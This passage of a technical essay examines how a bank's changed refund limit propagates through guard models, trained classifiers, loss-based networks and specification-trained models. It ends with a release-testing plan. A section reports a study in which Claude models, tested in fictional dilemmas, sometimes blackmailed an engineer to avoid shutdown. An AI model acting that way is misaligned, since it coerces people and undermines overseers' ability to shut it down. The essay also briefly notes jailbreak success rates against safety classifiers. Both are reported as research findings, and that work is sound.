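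For each training example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 produces ten translations, and a solver groups those that mean the same thing. If one group dominates, the method uses a translation from that group. If the result is less clear, Claude chooses between the two biggest groups. If the translations disagree widely, the method merges the top two or discards the example. The method then trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the chosen translations.

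This training raised the small model's first-attempt accuracy from 15.6% to 44.1% on FOLIO, a set of general logic problems. A typical translation took about 4 seconds, compared with almost 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hou and colleagues reported no accuracy figures for policy documents and did not test what happens when a rule changes after training.

The risk for the bank is therefore an inference. Suppose the training examples include many customers asking for $400, each with the translation `isLargeRefund = false`. The new description sets the limit at $300, but the small model may still produce the old translation. Agreement among the ten translations would not reveal the problem, because the large model produced them all from the old description. The bank would have to regenerate the examples that use the changed variable and retrain the small model, and the old limit could persist until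 it did.

### Guard models that take the policy text as input

A guard model is a separate model that judges messages or actions, for example by checking an agent's replies for promises it isn't allowed to make. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two guard models. With each request, the developer supplies a written policy and the text to check, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. To lower the threshold, the bank edits one sentence of the policy, without retraining anything.

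Newer guards do this with much less computing. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion for the larger of OpenAI's two. The policy is a yes-or-no question, and the model returns a score from 0 to 1 instead of written reasoning. The bank might ask, "Does this reply promise a refund above $300 without a supervisor's approval?" *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a small model can match or outperform much larger guards that have fixed categories of harm.

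Supplying the new text doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow it. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, tested this directly with a guard of 2 billion parameters. They edited five kinds of rule, such as who may receive a document and how long a company may keep data, without retraining the model. For each kind, they wrote six cases in which the edit changed the right answer and six in which it did not. The guard gives two separate outputs, and these are the numbers it got right:

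| Output | Right answer changed | Right answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

One edit, which closely resembles the bank's, shortened the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30. The first output remained "compliant" in all six cases that the new limit had turned into violations. The second output changed correctly in those cases, but it also labelled six cases of keeping data for 14 days as unsafe, although both limits allow that.

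A larger guard would probably handle numbers better, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that five kinds of rule is a small number. But a bank that looked at only one of the two outputs could easily have concluded that the edit had worked or that it had failed, depending on which one it looked at.

Guards can learn to follow policy edits if their training includes such edits. For *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built training data in which the same record of an agent's actions appears under different policies. Some versions of a policy change a threshold or an exception, which changes the right verdict. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly describes relabelling examples under edited rules. Mistral's training data contains texts that break one policy but not another very similar one.

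Feng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter guard judged 89.3% of their test cases correctly. Two earlier guard families, Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard, scored between 59% and 67% on the same test, where guessing would score about 50%. Part of the lead probably comes from training the new guard on data built the same way as the test. On another benchmark, DynaBench, Feng and colleagues' guard scored 72% and the larger DynaGuard model scored 80%. A bank should therefore test a guard on its own policy edits before relying on the scores from either benchmark.

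*BabelSafe* (2026) reports that a guard performed about equally well on old rules and on rules added in a later stage of training. When the guard judged a model's responses, for example, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.66 for the old rules and 0.67 for the new ones. This is good evidence that learning new rules did not make the guard forget old ones. It doesn't show what happens when an existing rule changes, because the paper compared different rules.

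A guard that takes the policy as input can apply a new rule from the next request, but only if every copy of the policy has changed. In *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, Eisele (2026) builds an example application with separate policies for public support and internal security research, each stored in a configuration file. The guard checks messages before and after the main model writes its answer. If the bank had a similar arrangement for its website and its call centre, an editor could easily update one policy and forget the other.

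Testers also need to check the guard's score, not just its verdict. Suppose the score for an unapproved $400 promise rises from 0.1 to 0.6 after the edit, but the bank blocks only replies that score above 0.7. The guard has responded to the new rule, but the promise still reaches the customer. A tester who records both would notice this and could adjust the cutoff.

Some components don't receive the edited text. In the system that Hu and colleagues built, the rules that an operator can edit affect a diagnosis of the action, but a separate call decides whether to allow the action. That call uses a default policy, so editing a rule can change the warning without changing the decision. Hu and colleagues designed it this way so that, for example, an investigator can save a phishing email that the guard correctly labels as harmful. Before relying on an edit, the bank should check which text each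 component receives.

These guards also take more computing to run than simpler classifiers. OpenAI has used up to 16% of total computing on safety reasoning in some launches. *LPG* (2026) points out that rules change faster than companies can retrain their models, but that a guard given a long policy as input must find the clauses that apply before it can judge anything.

Accuracy can also suffer when a model checks several policies at once. OpenAI tested its guards this way, counting a result as correct only if every label was right. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger guard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%. Under such strict scoring, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right only about 48% of the time, if its errors were independent. Still, a bank that puts its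 whole handbook into one request should expect more mistakes than one that asks about a single rule.

To save computing, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model examines. This can undo the benefit of giving that model a new policy, because a classifier trained on the old policy may pass over messages that the new one forbids, and the model will then never receive them.

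### Classifiers trained on examples

A traditional classifier infers the rule from thousands of examples labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. It doesn't take the policy text as input, so changing the policy requires retraining, as OpenAI explains.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in January 2025, learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules. The rules describe what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. The language model writes prompts and answers of each kind, then rewrites them in other languages and styles, including those used in jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. One classifier learns from these examples to screen what users send, and another to screen what the main model writes. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of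 jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

If the bank trained a classifier this way to catch improper promises, its written rules would include a sentence about refunds above $500. Editing that sentence takes a minute, but the classifier stays the same until the bank also changes the examples and retrains it.

Only old replies that promise between $300 and $500 without approval need a new label. If the bank adds new examples but leaves those labels in place, the training data will contradict itself, and the classifier may approve some $400 promises and reject others. The bank also needs new examples close to the new limit, because the old set may contain many refunds of $499 and $501 but few of $299 and $301.

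The classifier applies the old limit until the bank has generated the examples, retrained the classifier, tested it and put it into service. According to Maginative, this process takes weeks, while updating a guard that reads the policy takes hours. To detect an outdated classifier, a tester can give it the same promise with amounts of $200, $400 and $600, and check whether the verdict changes between $200 and $400. The test needs several wordings of the promise, because the classifier may have learned to recognise particular phrases.

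In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. A light classifier screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second one that uses more compute. The system also uses probes, small classifiers whose input is the main model's internal activity. This design takes much less compute to run, but it has more components that could still apply an old rule after the rule changes. Retraining only the second classifier would not help with a $400 promise that the first one fails to send on. A probe may also need retraining when the company replaces the main model, even if no rule has changed.

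Trained classifiers remain useful despite this extra work. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. That accuracy may well justify retraining for a rule that rarely changes, such as a ban on instructions for chemical weapons, but it doesn't for a refund limit that the bank adjusts several times a year.

### Networks trained with a rule in the loss

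Before language models could take a policy as input, researchers tried to build logical rules into the training of smaller neural networks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a well-known method, semantic loss, in 2018. It is now mainly of historical interest for this kind of work, but it shows why editing a rule leaves a trained network unchanged.

A loss is a number that measures how bad a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Semantic loss measures how likely the outputs are to break a rule:

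```
loss = −log(probability that the outputs satisfy the rule)
```

Suppose a network labels complaints. For one message, it gives a probability of 0.9 that the customer is reporting a duplicate charge and 0.4 that the customer is reporting fraud. The bank's original rule is that each complaint has exactly one of these reasons. It later decides that a complaint can have both, so the rule becomes "at least one". Treating the two outputs as independent and using natural logarithms gives:

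| Rule | Probability that the outputs satisfy it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 | 0.54 |
| At least one | 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94 | 0.06 |

The new rule reduces the loss from 0.54 to 0.06, but the network still gives 0.9 and 0.4 for this message because its weights don't change until somebody trains it again.

Retraining with the new loss might not be enough either. Under "exactly one", a second reason would break the rule, so a small increase in the 0.4 output raises the loss by about 1.4 times that increase, and training strongly lowers the output. Under "at least one", the same increase reduces the loss by only about 0.1 times its size. A network that has learned to suppress second reasons would get little correction from the new rule alone. To correct this, the network also needs labelled complaints in which both reasons are present.

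Testing whether the network has learned the new rule requires a message that the two rules treat differently, such as "You charged me twice, and I didn't make the second payment." A network that still reflects the old rule would tend to report only one reason. A low loss doesn't prove that the network has learned the new rule, since outputs of 1 and 0 satisfy both rules perfectly.

Later methods gave people more control. In 2021, Seo and colleagues described a network whose user can adjust a rule's influence after training. In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues replaced a network's last layer with one whose outputs always satisfy the rule, whereas semantic loss only makes violations less likely. Changing a rule that is built into a network's structure still requires new work.

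The guard models that take a policy as input avoid this by learning to apply whatever rule they receive. Feng and colleagues train their guard by rewarding it for naming the rules an agent broke in the policy given in the prompt. An exact list gets 1, a malformed answer gets −1, and most partly correct lists fall in between. The training objective therefore stays the same when the bank changes its threshold.

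### Models trained on a written specification

Some companies train general-purpose models on a document that describes how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which is separate from the rules behind the classifiers. Anthropic gives it a central role in training but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. OpenAI also trains its main reasoning models on its safety policies. A bank could try the same on a smaller scale by fine-tuning (further training) its agent's model on the staff handbook, so that the agent's instructions could be shorter.

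The best recent evidence on what such training achieves is about ethics, not numerical limits. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models and tested them in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
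|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice data was the least like the test, and it needed only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the larger dilemma set. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on close copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem, and that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

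These results suggest that the bank could teach its model *why* large refunds need approval. The model might then be more careful with refunds in general, including in situations that the handbook doesn't cover. But the model can't work out from "supervisors catch mistakes" that the limit is $300 instead of $500, so it needs another source for that number.

Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from questions and answers. New documents about the $300 limit might work, but they would have to outweigh every older document, example and conversation that mentions $500. The study didn't test changing one detail of a specification the model had already learned.

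Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, in which only some training methods carried over to new situations. For a small rule edit, it suggests that the context of the training matters. A bank that trains its model on customer chats about the $300 limit may find that the model applies the limit in chats but still uses $500 when it drafts an email or summarises a case for a supervisor.

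It may also be hard to replace a specification by repeating only the last stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had learned earlier. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of limits, but if it is, fine-tuning on the new handbook could leave some influence from the old one.

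The old limit can therefore persist until the next round of training, and possibly after it. A bank that rents its model from another company can't choose when that company retrains it. A new version of the model may also follow the bank's instructions differently even though no rule has changed, so the bank should repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

Asking the model "What is the refund limit?" is a useful first test, but a tester should also give it a request from a customer who wants a $400 refund and check what it does. Kutasov and colleagues treat it as a key risk that a model may recite a rule without following it. In their experiments, though, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better.

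### A release test for every component

The bank can test all of these components with one small set of refunds. The most important are the ones that the old and new rules treat differently, which the comparison of the two versions has already identified. For this change, those are refunds above $300 and up to $500 with no approval for that charge. The bank might choose refunds of $301, $400 and $500.

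It also needs controls, which are cases where the right answer stays the same. A $300 refund without approval should still go through, and so should a $400 refund with approval. A $501 refund without approval should still fail. Controls catch a component that has become too strict, like the guard that flagged keeping data for 14 days.

Each component needs the case in the form that it receives in normal use:

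| Component | Test input for $400 without approval | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The refund call | Blocked |
| Agent | A customer asking for the money | Asks a supervisor before promising anything |
| Translator and solver | "Your $400 refund needs no approval." | Invalid |
| Guard with policy text | A reply promising the money | Violation, with a score above the bank's cutoff |
| Classifier trained on examples | The same reply in several wordings | Violation |
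| Network with the rule in its loss | The amount and approval status | Approval needed |
| Model trained on the handbook | A chat, an email and a case summary | Uses $300 in all three |

The bank should report the changed cases separately from the controls. When Hu and colleagues split one category of action into two, their guard misjudged all four cases that depended on the new distinction, but it was still right in 20 of 24 cases overall, or 83%. Similarly, if the bank tested three changed refunds and 97 unchanged ones, a component that ignored the new threshold could score 97%.

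Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so passing a test once is weak evidence. Ruling out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 tests without a failure. Some of the tests should use wordings that nobody has used for training or for adjusting the instructions.

The gate's log provides a further test after release. Each blocked refund between $300 and $500 means the agent tried to pay without the approval it now needs. These blocks should fall close to zero once the agent is using the new limit. If their number holds steady, that suggests some copy of the old limit remains. The log won't show promises the agent made without calling the refund tool, so somebody should also read a sample of its replies.

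If a component fails and retraining would take weeks, the bank doesn't always have to delay the release. It could switch off an outdated classifier that only duplicates the gate's work, or have a person review any reply that mentions an amount between $300 and $500. The gate still prevents the money from leaving. The bank should be more cautious when the outdated component is the only control, for example when no gate checks the promises made in an email.

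When the bank tightens a limit, it should update the agent before the gate. For a few minutes, the agent will ask for approvals that the gate doesn't yet require, which wastes a little of the supervisors' time. If the gate changes first, the agent will promise things that the gate then blocks. When the bank loosens a limit, it should update the gate first. In an emergency such as fraud, stopping the money matters more than avoiding broken promises, so the bank should update the gate immediately and the agent as soon as possible afterwards.

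### Rules outside the model and rules trained in

Supporters of keeping rules outside the model can point to how quickly and precisely the bank can edit the gate. It can change a number in seconds, compare the two versions and restore the old one if something goes wrong. Nobody can do this with a rule that training has spread across billions of weights, or even list all the rules a model has learned.

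But an agent that knows nothing of the rules works badly. It makes promises that the gate then stops it from keeping, and the gate can't check what the agent says to customers outside its tool calls. The $300 limit is a small part of what a good refund agent has to know, and training is better suited to the rules about tone and common sense that code can't enforce. Training also avoids processing a long policy with every request.

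Whether a rule should be trained into the model or kept outside it depends on how often the rule changes and whether a small error matters. Limits, dates and lists of approved people should stay outside the model, because they can change at any time and a nearly correct value is still wrong. Recognising that a customer is distressed or asking for compensation requires judgement that is hard to write down and seldom changes, so it makes sense to train the model to do it. The purpose of a rule can be both trained into the model and kept outside it.

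The agent still needs the current refund limit before it speaks to a customer. The safest approach is to generate that sentence of the agent's instructions from the approved formal rule, using the same fixed templates that show the rule to reviewers. Alternatively, the agent could call a tool that returns the current limit. Either way, when the bank changes 500 to 300, nobody has to remember to update a second copy. The language model may still fail to apply the limit, so the gate has to check every refund.
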